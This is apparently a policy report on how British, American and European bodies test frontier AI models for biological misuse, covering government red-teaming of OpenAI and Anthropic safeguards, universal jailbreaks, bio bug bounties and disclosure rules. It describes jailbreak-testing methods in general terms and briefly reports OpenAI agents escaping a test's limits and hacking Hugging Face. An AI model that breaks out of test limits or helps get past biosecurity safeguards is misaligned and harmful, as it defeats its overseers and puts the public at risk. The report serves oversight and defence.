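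AISI works with Dstl, the National Cyber Security Centre, the Home Office and what it calls the national security community. Dstl is the obvious partner for biology, since its Porton Down site is one of three that the government is building into a network of national biosecurity centres. Some of AISI's staff come from the intelligence agencies, including Adam Beaumont, its interim director in May 2026, who had been a senior AI official at GCHQ.

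AISI is not in charge of British biosecurity. The national strategy makes the government's counter-proliferation centre responsible for preventing biological weapons, and the UK Health Security Agency responsible for monitoring disease. AISI can tell these bodies what a new model makes easier, but they decide what to do about it.

### How a finding travels

The government needed access to the companies' models before it could make findings about them, and the terms of access took months to settle. In June 2023 Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access", which nobody had yet defined. The government asked for the models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run a copy of it. The companies refused because they feared that other governments would ask for the same, and because they had spent millions of dollars protecting the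 weights from theft.

That September the taskforce still described the companies' commitment as "deep model access", in a passage that the forum post *[Linkpost] Frontier AI Taskforce* reproduces. The testers got shallower access. Officials dropped their request once it became clear that they could do the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and privately admitted that asking had been a mistake.

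This meant testing models on the companies' own computers, where employees might watch. Some researchers worried that a company could learn what the tests were and adjust its model to pass them. TIME reports that, as a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves.

AISI staff use harmless substitutes in their tests rather than entering classified information into the models. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said that if a model can give detailed advice about a harmless virus, it can do the same for a dangerous one. That is plausible for general laboratory skills, but less certain when a developer has removed information about particular pathogens from the training data, because the model might then do well on the substitute and badly on the dangerous pathogen. The government had justified a state institute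 partly by saying that some tests require very sensitive knowledge. If that knowledge never goes into the model, staff must use it mainly to choose the questions and judge the answers.

AISI next tells the developer privately about worrying abilities and weak safeguards, and may suggest remedies that have worked elsewhere. Davies told the New York Times, in an article that The Indian Express reprinted in May 2026, that companies try to fix the problems and then report back.

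The institute also briefs governments. Its agenda lists the rest of the UK government, the US government and national security partners as the main audiences, followed by other countries with similar institutes. A briefing can give ministers a reason to act on things besides the model, such as vaccines or laboratory security. These briefings are normally private, but the directors published their letter of November 2026 because the prime minister asked them to, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

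The public learns of AISI's findings last and in the least detail. AISI sometimes publishes quickly, as in April 2026, when it released findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, but those findings dealt mainly with cyberattacks. For biology, people outside government mostly see summaries that combine results from many models without naming them. In other cases the developer mentions the testing in documents that accompany a release, as OpenAI did for o1 and Anthropic for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some tests are kept secret. AISI examined Google's Gemini Ultra before its release, but the public learned of the test only when three people told TIME about it. Two of them said it had found no significant new risk.

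### What AISI keeps private

AISI says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives because the work is sensitive. According to TIME, AISI also often does not disclose its test results, or whether companies have acted on them, for security and intellectual property reasons.

The security argument for keeping the details of biological tests secret is strong, because they are an information hazard. Published questions can also end up in training data, which makes a good score weak evidence of a model's ability. AISI shares its tools more freely. It has released Inspect, its software for running tests, so that other governments and companies can write their own tests.

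Security seems a much weaker reason for silence about whether a company fixed a problem. AISI could say that it had reported a serious biological weakness, and whether the company had repaired it by the release date, without describing the weakness. This might embarrass the company, and it could point attackers to a model with an open flaw, but AISI could avoid the second risk by waiting for the repair before publishing. Without this information, Parliament and the public have to trust that private reports lead to safer models.

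### Staff and money

AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, compared with more than 30 technical researchers two years earlier. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the British government but low for the AI industry. Some gave up pay packages worth millions to join. Recruitment was difficult from the start. In Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, the taskforce describes persuading leading researchers to work for the government as its hardest challenge.

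Keeping people is also difficult. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the leadership passed from Ilott to Beaumont and then to Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung joined from OpenAI in 2023 and became chief technology officer, but gave up that post at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She stays on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

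The government started the institute with £100 million. By May 2026 its backing had reached £360 million, according to the New York Times. In October the Treasury announced another £120 million, which would bring the total to £480 million if the two sums don't overlap. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for research, technical standards and testing new systems. It gives no period for the spending and reserves none of it for biology. The package also pays for the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will be a separate non-profit.

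WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report from the end of November, puts the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's. That implies AISI receives about $80 million (£60 million) a year. At that rate, the new money would pay for two more years at the institute's present size, or for a substantial expansion if it has to be spent sooner. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, calls AISI the best-funded government agency that regularly tests the most advanced models.

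### Access without legal power

This funding does not give AISI the right to see a model. Before the 2024 election the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI, but by January 2025 no such rules had reached Parliament. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, was still asking whether voluntary commitments were enough in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She wrote it after OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In late November the prime minister asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing, but he did not say that they would have to accept it.

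The institute depends on AI companies for access, so it has to stay on good terms with them. TIME reports that after the argument over weights, officials thought it more important to keep the companies cooperative than to press them and risk losing access. Irving told the magazine that such a relationship is hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". The government also wants things from these companies that are unrelated to safety. In the press release that renamed the institute, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

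AISI's defenders reply that trust and technical skill have won the institute access that no law had provided. There is good evidence for this. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. When Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. Britain's only leading developer, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, so the government couldn't have relied on ordinary jurisdiction to get this access. Skill matters because Davies and his colleagues find weaknesses that companies can then repair, whereas less able testers would be a burden.

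A reputation for neutrality may help too. Reid describes the British strategy as an attempt to be an "honest broker", in contrast to the European Union's heavier regulation. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits AISI with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China, but considers its position delicate as calls for regulation grow.

The reply is convincing about how AISI gained access to the companies, but less so about what it can do with that access. AISI receives no information about how companies train their leading models, which is a handicap in biology. Removing hazardous data before training is one possible safeguard, but AISI can't verify that a company has done so without knowing what went into the model. Irving also accepts that the tests cannot rule out every risk, and that some of the experiments that would give more confidence can only happen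 at the companies for now. He has said that AISI will ask for weights again if it needs them, but the companies can refuse again.

Good relations with a developer would matter least if AISI found that its model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon and the developer wanted to release it anyway. AISI could warn the company, then ministers, and perhaps the public. There is no public record of it having to do this over a biological risk, so the evidence that the voluntary system works comes mostly from cases where both sides wanted it to. The system also works only with companies that take part, and a developer that expects a bad result has the most reason to stay away.

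A law could deal with some of this without giving AISI a veto. Parliament could require developers to notify the institute before releasing a very capable model in Britain, to let it run tests, and to answer its questions about training data. AISI would still need skilled staff to make use of that access, and companies might offer only the minimum the law required instead of the help they now volunteer. But AISI would no longer need to worry that an unwelcome finding might lose it access to the next model. A power to block releases would go further, but it would give companies a reason to hide problems from testers who now hear about them early. Britain could also enforce a block only at home, so an American company could still release the same model elsewhere.

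## How do government testers report weak biological safeguards to developers?

Voluntary testing should work best when the problem is a weak safeguard, because the developer usually wants to repair it as much as the government does. Testers can send the details straight to the engineers, and nobody else needs to see them. The best-documented case is UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards between May and August 2025. Almost everything the public knows about it comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the work took place and that the institute had access to non-public tools and safeguard details, then refers readers to the companies for the rest.

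### Testing OpenAI's safeguards

AISI's testers were looking for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give an answer that its developer has forbidden, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests. Someone planning a biological attack would need answers to many questions, so a universal jailbreak is much more useful to them than a trick that works once. AISI also found that the answers it obtained this way were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

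OpenAI gave the testers several things that the public doesn't get:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
- "helpful-only" versions of its models, with certain guardrails removed
- its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the written reasoning of its monitoring models, which are AI systems that check conversations for dangerous content

It also switched off selected protections during the tests, including the system that bans accounts, so that AISI could examine one part of the defences at a time.

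AISI attacked a prototype and reported what it found, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI dealt directly with the technical staff working on each problem. OpenAI also used findings from earlier tests to build special versions of its system for later ones. This testing continued through the release of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. ChatGPT agent was the first system that OpenAI treated as "High" risk in biology, so its safeguards mattered more than those of any earlier OpenAI release.

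AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI judged how serious each one was and decided what to do about it. Some reports led to engineering changes in the product, some to corrections in how the system enforced OpenAI's policies, and others to extra training for the classifiers. OpenAI also kept a set of AISI's jailbreaks and used it to measure whether its monitors were improving. Testing the whole product as a user would meet it was especially useful because it uncovered configuration mistakes that let some content escape moderation. A test of the model alone would probably have missed them.

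OpenAI says that AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end of testing. Universal attacks on the full system then required sophisticated techniques, and the testers set off many moderation flags while developing them. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably detect a real attacker and eventually lead to a ban. That is reasonable for one person working from one account, but less reassuring if attackers can return under another name after a ban, or develop an attack on another company's model and then use it on OpenAI's.

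In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how serious the weaknesses were, how long each repair took, whether it repaired all of them, or which ones AISI found after the products were on sale. An outsider would need these facts to judge the result. OpenAI's policies defined what counted as biological misuse, so AISI was testing whether the safeguards enforced the company's rules. A request that those rules wrongly allowed would not have counted as a failure.

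### Testing Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on the same day as OpenAI's account, describes the company's work with AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. The two institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and answers, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic developed these filters mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

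Anthropic gave testers access similar to what OpenAI gave, and in some ways more generous. Testers received versions of the models with protections ranging from none to the full set, along with documents on how the safeguards were built and a record of known weaknesses. They could also see a classifier's score for each attempt. The teams were in contact every day during critical periods.

The testers found weaknesses both before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them one by one, but it redesigned its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the redesign to the severity of the flaw. Anthropic says the flaw belonged to a wider class, so a patch would have stopped that particular attack but left similar ones open. The difference matters for triage because a developer that ranks reports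 only by potential harm may overlook a minor flaw that reveals a bad design.

CyberScoop also reports that the companies shared training data with the governments. Neither company lists training data in its own account, and AISI's post mentions only non-public tools and safeguard details, so CyberScoop may be mistaken.

Anthropic does not give the number of reports, so readers cannot tell whether its safeguards had more flaws than OpenAI's. Both companies were describing their own repairs and had reason to present the work as a success. But they admitted that government testers had got past defences they were relying on for models already in public use, and they would probably have said less if they were writing only for publicity.

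### Why access and repetition find more

A tester without access to each safeguard sees only whether the system answered. If no answer comes back, the tester can't tell whether the model declined, a filter blocked the question, or a second filter blocked the answer. A government tester with that access can find out which safeguard worked and whether the others would have failed. If only one of the three is stopping an attack, the system is weaker than it looks, and the developer can repair the other two before anyone gets past the one that works.

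Each kind of access removes some guesswork. The internal guidance shows what the developer is trying to block. Classifier scores show whether an attempt came close to succeeding, while an outsider would see the same refusal every time. A helpful-only model shows what an unprotected answer would contain, so testers can tell whether a jailbreak produced real help or only a vague reply. With bans turned off, testers don't lose days each time the system catches them.

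The same access makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI rightly points out that AISI could find failures that would be much harder for a real attacker to reach without AISI's tools and skills, so an ordinary criminal could not necessarily exploit every flaw AISI reports. Finding flaws this way is still safer, because the developer can't know which of its internal documents will leak or how skilled its attackers will be.

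Repeated rounds of testing help because safeguards change. A repair can fail or open a gap somewhere else, and a single test before release would catch neither problem. Testers also learn more about a flaw as they study it. In July 2025, CAISI found two computer security flaws, unrelated to biology, in ChatGPT agent and at first thought them useless to an attacker. On further analysis, it discovered that they could be part of an attack that worked about half the time. CAISI would have missed this if it had stopped at its first judgement. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

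A weakness of long collaboration is that safeguards trained on one team's attacks may do better in that team's next tests without getting better against anyone else's attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a partial remedy. The company tested the model on a fixed set of jailbreak attempts, some about biology. Half of the set came from an automated attacker whose work OpenAI had not used in training. The company also ran regression tests, which check that jailbreaks from earlier rounds still fail. The published scores for the fixed set cover only the model's own refusals, without the classifiers that protect the finished product.

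### The 2026 rounds

The public record for 2026 covers computer security better than biology. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that when AISI examined the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. In February, AISI had announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, it agreed to work with Microsoft on safeguard testing, among other subjects.

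The main public change to a biological safeguard that year came in August, when Anthropic updated Claude Fable 5's classifier to let through many more harmless questions. Anthropic rewrote the rules that tell the classifier what to block, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It then checked that the new version would still generally block harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic doesn't say whether AISI or CAISI took part.

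Loosening a safeguard needs outside testing as much as adding one does. Anthropic had deliberately set the first classifier to block some almost certainly harmless questions as a safety margin, and the update narrowed that margin. A request that hides its purpose now needs less disguise to get past the filter. Anthropic may well have had governments test the new version without disclosing it. It did work with the US government on a biology access programme, which it announced in September alongside Fable 5.1.

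### Advice on reports from outsiders

Most people who find a jailbreak don't work for a government and have no weekly meeting with the developer. In September 2025 AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, published advice on how companies should handle reports from these people. The advice, AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, adapts the rules for reporting software bugs to ways of bypassing AI safeguards. It covers programmes that pay for reports and those that accept reports without paying. Rowe explains in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the advice draws on the NCSC's research and on AISI's experience of testing safeguards and judging a public red-teaming contest.

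According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, companies should put their own security in order before inviting anyone to report flaws. They need a working process for managing flaws, or reports will pile up without anyone acting on them. They should also look for and deal with weaknesses themselves, so that they don't pay outsiders to find the obvious ones. The programme then needs a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as success, and reports that staff can easily track, for instance by number, and reproduce.

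AISI and the NCSC warn that sorting the reports may take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't in itself make a model safer. They leave unresolved what rewards would attract the right people, how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where someone will use the model, and how to handle an attack that works on several companies' models. They also don't settle how open a programme should be, which is the main dispute over biological bounties.

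### Biological bug bounties

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic both run one for biology, on these terms:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Applicants whom the company accepts | Applicants whom the company accepts, through the bounty platform HackerOne |
| What earns the top reward | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge | A new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers to a private list of harmful biological questions |
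| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| What stays confidential | Under the GPT-5.5 terms, all prompts, answers, findings and communications | Jailbreaks (including repaired ones), the questions, details of the safeguards and models, and other participants' names |

Anthropic and OpenAI have both raised their rewards for jailbreaks. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in an early programme. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions, and in April 2026 it offered the same amount for only five questions in its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*. It doubled the reward in July 2026 and made the programme permanent (OpenAI, 2026). The higher rewards may mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find, or that too few skilled people applied for the old ones.

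Triage is a large part of the work of running a bounty. In a one-week public challenge in February 2025, 339 people had more than 300,000 conversations with a protected version of Claude, and four teams shared $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Most of those conversations would never have become reports, and software can do some of the sorting. But in biology, deciding whether a successful answer is accurate and detailed enough to be dangerous takes a specialist who can be trusted with it. Limiting a bounty to accepted applicants and a fixed list of questions keeps this work manageable.

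The limits also exclude people. The NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, which is the basis for the 2025 advice, recommends an easily found web form that accepts anonymous reports. Biological bounties require researchers to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) lets participants disclose that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to disclose almost anything else.

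In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers outside these programmes have no safe way to report a biological jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Google has said that bounties don't suit jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

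They also object that the companies grade the reports themselves, usually by unpublished criteria, even though a serious jailbreak is embarrassing for them. Companies may also have a legal reason to ignore reports, since a written record of a known danger could help someone who later sues for negligence. Both writers have an interest in the matter, as Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has submitted reports of his own. But their main complaint is easy to check against the published terms, which support it.

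The companies have good reason to keep the prompts and answers secret. Both remain an information hazard even after a flaw is fixed, since a prompt that no longer works on one model may work on another. Terms that also stop a researcher from warning a government are harder to justify. AISI can learn every detail of a flaw that its own staff find, but a bounty hunter who finds the same flaw may need the developer's permission to tell AISI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest making an exception for governments and letting researchers describe their findings in general terms once the developer has had time to fix the flaws.

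Anthropic already has more open reporting rules for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 than for biological ones. Anyone may report a cyber jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this openness came from outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly cut off access to the model over its cyber abilities. Biology may deserve stricter rules about publication, since nobody can patch the human body like software, but that doesn't justify the other differences, such as who may submit a report.

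### What a fix proves

A successful repair shows that a known attack no longer works, but it is much weaker evidence about attacks nobody has tried. With ordinary software, an engineer can often find the faulty line of code and show that the new version behaves correctly. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Batalis's guide, points out that an AI model's flaws are harder to pinpoint because data shapes the model more than a programmer's logic does. Retraining a classifier on a jailbreak may block many similar attempts or only close copies, and the developer has to test to find out which.

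The best public evidence of general improvement is AISI's comparison of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older system, using a weakness that was already public. Finding one in the newer system took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. This comparison is the source of the "40-fold" improvement in the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

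That is real progress, but seven hours is still only a working day for an expert. The comparison covers just two unnamed systems, and the older one was vulnerable to a publicly available attack, so the ratio may overstate the improvement. Automated attacks could also reduce the expert time needed, even if the safeguards stay the same.

Other companies may not have improved as much. AISI found large differences between systems and attributed them mainly to how much effort and money each company had spent on its defences, as quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Total testing time is also a poor guide. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns, but if the testers all tried similar things, the last thousand hours may have added little.

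Comparing the flaws that separate teams find would reveal more about how many remain. Suppose that government testers find 12 flaws in a safeguard and bounty hunters find 10. If 6 of them are the same, a standard method that ecologists use to count animals gives an estimate of 20 flaws in total (12 × 10 ÷ 6). The two teams have found 16 of these, so 4 remain. If only 2 are the same, the estimate rises to 60, and 40 remain. The true number is probably higher in both cases, because both teams will tend to miss the flaws that are hardest to find.

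Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave figures for this kind of overlap in its 2025 account. They would first have to agree on what counts as one flaw, which is difficult because a small change to a jailbreak can produce another that also works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in each of two leading models. A dozen good repairs might remove most of these jailbreaks if they are variations on a few weaknesses, but would hardly reduce the number if the jailbreaks are mostly unrelated.

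## What have the United States, the European Union and other governments set up?

Most governments that test AI models for biological risk, including Britain's, depend on the developers' consent. The United States made some reporting compulsory for about a year, then dropped the requirement. Since August 2026, European Union officials have been able to demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses.

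### The American order of 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies and normally can't impose duties on private companies, but this one relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), the order's official text, required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the models' weights and the results of their red-teaming. Until official testing guidance existed, they also had to include any results on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. The order did not require such tests, so companies had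 to report these results only if they had run the tests.

The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The lower threshold addressed the danger that fairly small biological models can pose. Evo 2, one of the genome models behind the AI-designed bacteriophages, took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations to train, about 20 times the biological threshold. The duty might still not have applied to Evo 2, because the order referred to companies and the Arc Institute, which developed it, is a non-profit.

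The order also required the Department of Homeland Security to assess how AI could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and the Department of Defense to commission the National Academies study of AI and the life sciences. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, had to write guidelines and benchmarks for testing dangerous capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity. Another provision covered DNA synthesis screening.

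President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, a briefing by the law firm Linklaters, interprets the revocation as a sign that he wanted lighter regulation. The reporting duty lapsed, along with the special threshold for biological models. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it. The National Academies still published their study, two months after the revocation.

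### From safety institute to standards centre

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. The institute never had a legal right to access developers' models, but in August 2024 it signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had also begun writing guidelines on how developers should manage the risk of misuse, including the risk that models could help people develop biological weapons.

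In October 2024 the institute published a request for information on AI models made for chemistry and biology. The institute asked how developers assess whether such a model could be misused, how they reduce that risk while keeping the model useful for research, and what happens when people connect these models to each other or to a chatbot. This was its main attempt to address biological AI models, which its agreements with chatbot companies did not cover. Comments closed in early December, seven weeks before the change of president. In January 2025 the institute included advice on chemical and biological misuse in a second draft of its guidelines, but the guidelines were still a draft when the institute ended.

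In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Like the renaming in Britain four months earlier, the change dropped "safety" from the name but kept biology in the remit. In autumn 2026 the centre was renamed again to match Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the "demonstrable risks" that the centre's evaluations will focus on. It describes the agreements with developers as voluntary and the tests that the centre leads as unclassified. The centre is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

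In October 2025 the centre chose a contractor, Signature Science (2025), to develop benchmarks for the chemical and biological capabilities of leading models, with orders capped at $3 million. Steph Guerra, a biologist who had worked on biosecurity in the White House, built up the government's ability to test models for national security risks while she was at NIST. She described this work in *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from RAND, the think tank she has since joined.

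One public product of the centre's partnerships is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the centre and published in October 2026. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. Scale presents the benchmark as a way to study uplift for novices, but measuring that would require a comparison group. The benchmark can still show where safeguards are poorly targeted.

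### The Action Plan and the 2026 agreements

The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. Its section on investing in biosecurity is mostly about DNA synthesis, but it also calls for CAISI to build and maintain national security tests for models with security agencies and research institutions. Elsewhere, the plan calls for CAISI to lead the evaluation of leading models for national security risks, with help from agencies that have expertise in CBRN weapons.

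The plan lists policies but does not bind companies. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations and finds that agencies have responded with model evaluations, new standards, grants and many requests for information. The plan's main contribution to biological testing was political backing for CAISI, whose predecessor the administration had just abolished.

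In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can take place in classified environments. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

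Forty evaluations is a lot of testing for a small organisation. The work also shows that voluntary cooperation can give testers access to unfinished models, which a company under a legal duty might have withheld. But the announcement doesn't state how many of the evaluations covered biology, what they found, or whether any led a company to change a release.

CAISI can test open models without an agreement with their developers. In 2026 it assessed two from Chinese companies, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. However, it could test each model only after its public release, when nobody could withdraw it any longer.

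### The June order and the September Accord

The next federal measure, Executive Order 14409, was mainly about hacking. Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, after abruptly postponing a nearly identical draft in late May. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens with a pledge not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It tells agencies to create a framework through which developers can give the government early access to advanced models. Lennett (2026) explains in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that cyber capabilities determine which models the framework covers, participation is voluntary, and nobody needs a licence to release a model. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees the order and a national security memorandum issued four days later as a turn towards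 caution by an administration that had given companies a fairly free hand.

In practice, the framework's cyber threshold will probably cover most chatbots that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the best general-purpose models tend to be good at both cybersecurity and biology. It would not cover models that only design viruses or proteins, since they can't hack. The revoked 2023 order had deliberately covered such models.

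The White House finalised the framework in early August but did not release it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework's subject as hacking. A month later the text was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies asked Trump to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, ARI, 2026). Secrecy is much easier to defend for test questions about pathogens than for the rules about who gets tested and what follows. While those rules are private, outsiders can't find out whether the framework deals with biology at all.

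On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether their systems behave as the designers intended, and to try to keep those systems from hacking in unintended ways. None of the reported terms is about biology. The Accord is voluntary, and the administration hasn't said how it will check compliance. Auditors could test biological safeguards under the first promise, since a model that gives out weapons advice is not behaving as intended. The main concern, however, was agents that had escaped their makers' control.

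The following weekend, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its four leaders come from intelligence, defence, trade regulation and the federal personnel office, and none of them runs a health agency.

At the end of 2026, the federal duty to report biological tests, introduced in 2023, has lapsed. The June order is in force, but it binds agencies and leaves companies free to decline. The Action Plan and the Accord are statements of policy, and either side can end the testing agreements. A California law in force since January 2026 does bind developers, mostly by requiring them to publish safety plans and report incidents. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

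### A testing centre without a director

CAISI's position weakened during 2026, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its director was hired in April and lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since done the job as well as his own. The centre also stopped publishing its assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why. CAISI officials were also informally asked to report to a White House office.

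In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. The official reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information.

Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might alter or mute findings on subjects including biological weapons to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both may be right, because a warning about a biological capability would reach people with authority sooner, but outsiders would have less reason to trust a finding of no danger from officials who work for a White House that wants American companies to win.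 Resuming publication of the assessments, at least where the details aren't hazardous, would answer much of the criticism.

### How European law treats the risk

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to look for biological risk. This duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that are as capable as the most advanced ones and could therefore do harm on a large scale. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. The Commission can also add models below it. Developers of models in this class must test them, including by red-teaming, assess and reduce the systemic risks, secure the models against theft, and report serious incidents.

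The Act's preamble gives, as one example of systemic risk, the ways a model could lower the barriers to making or using CBRN weapons, but the articles that impose these duties don't mention biology. The practical detail is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code lists four risks that a developer must always assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Its definition of CBRN risk includes accidents as well as attacks. It covers both models that let more people carry out an attack and models that make an attack worse, the two effects the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes.

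A developer that follows the Code first works out how its model could contribute to a biological attack. It then gathers evidence, for instance from question sets, red-teaming or uplift studies, and should give testers access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It must compare the results with risk tiers that it set in advance and defined by measurable capabilities, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or hold back, restrict or withdraw the model. It sends a report on all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, normally by the time the model goes on the market.

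The tiers closely resemble the capability thresholds that companies already publish. Companies still write them, but they can no longer quietly drop them, and officials can question them. The Code also requires independent outside testing, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified tester. The second exception could matter in biology, since few organisations have both the expertise and the security to do this work.

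Signing the Code is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission how it does so by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

### What the Commission can now do

The duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to:

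- demand documents and information from a developer
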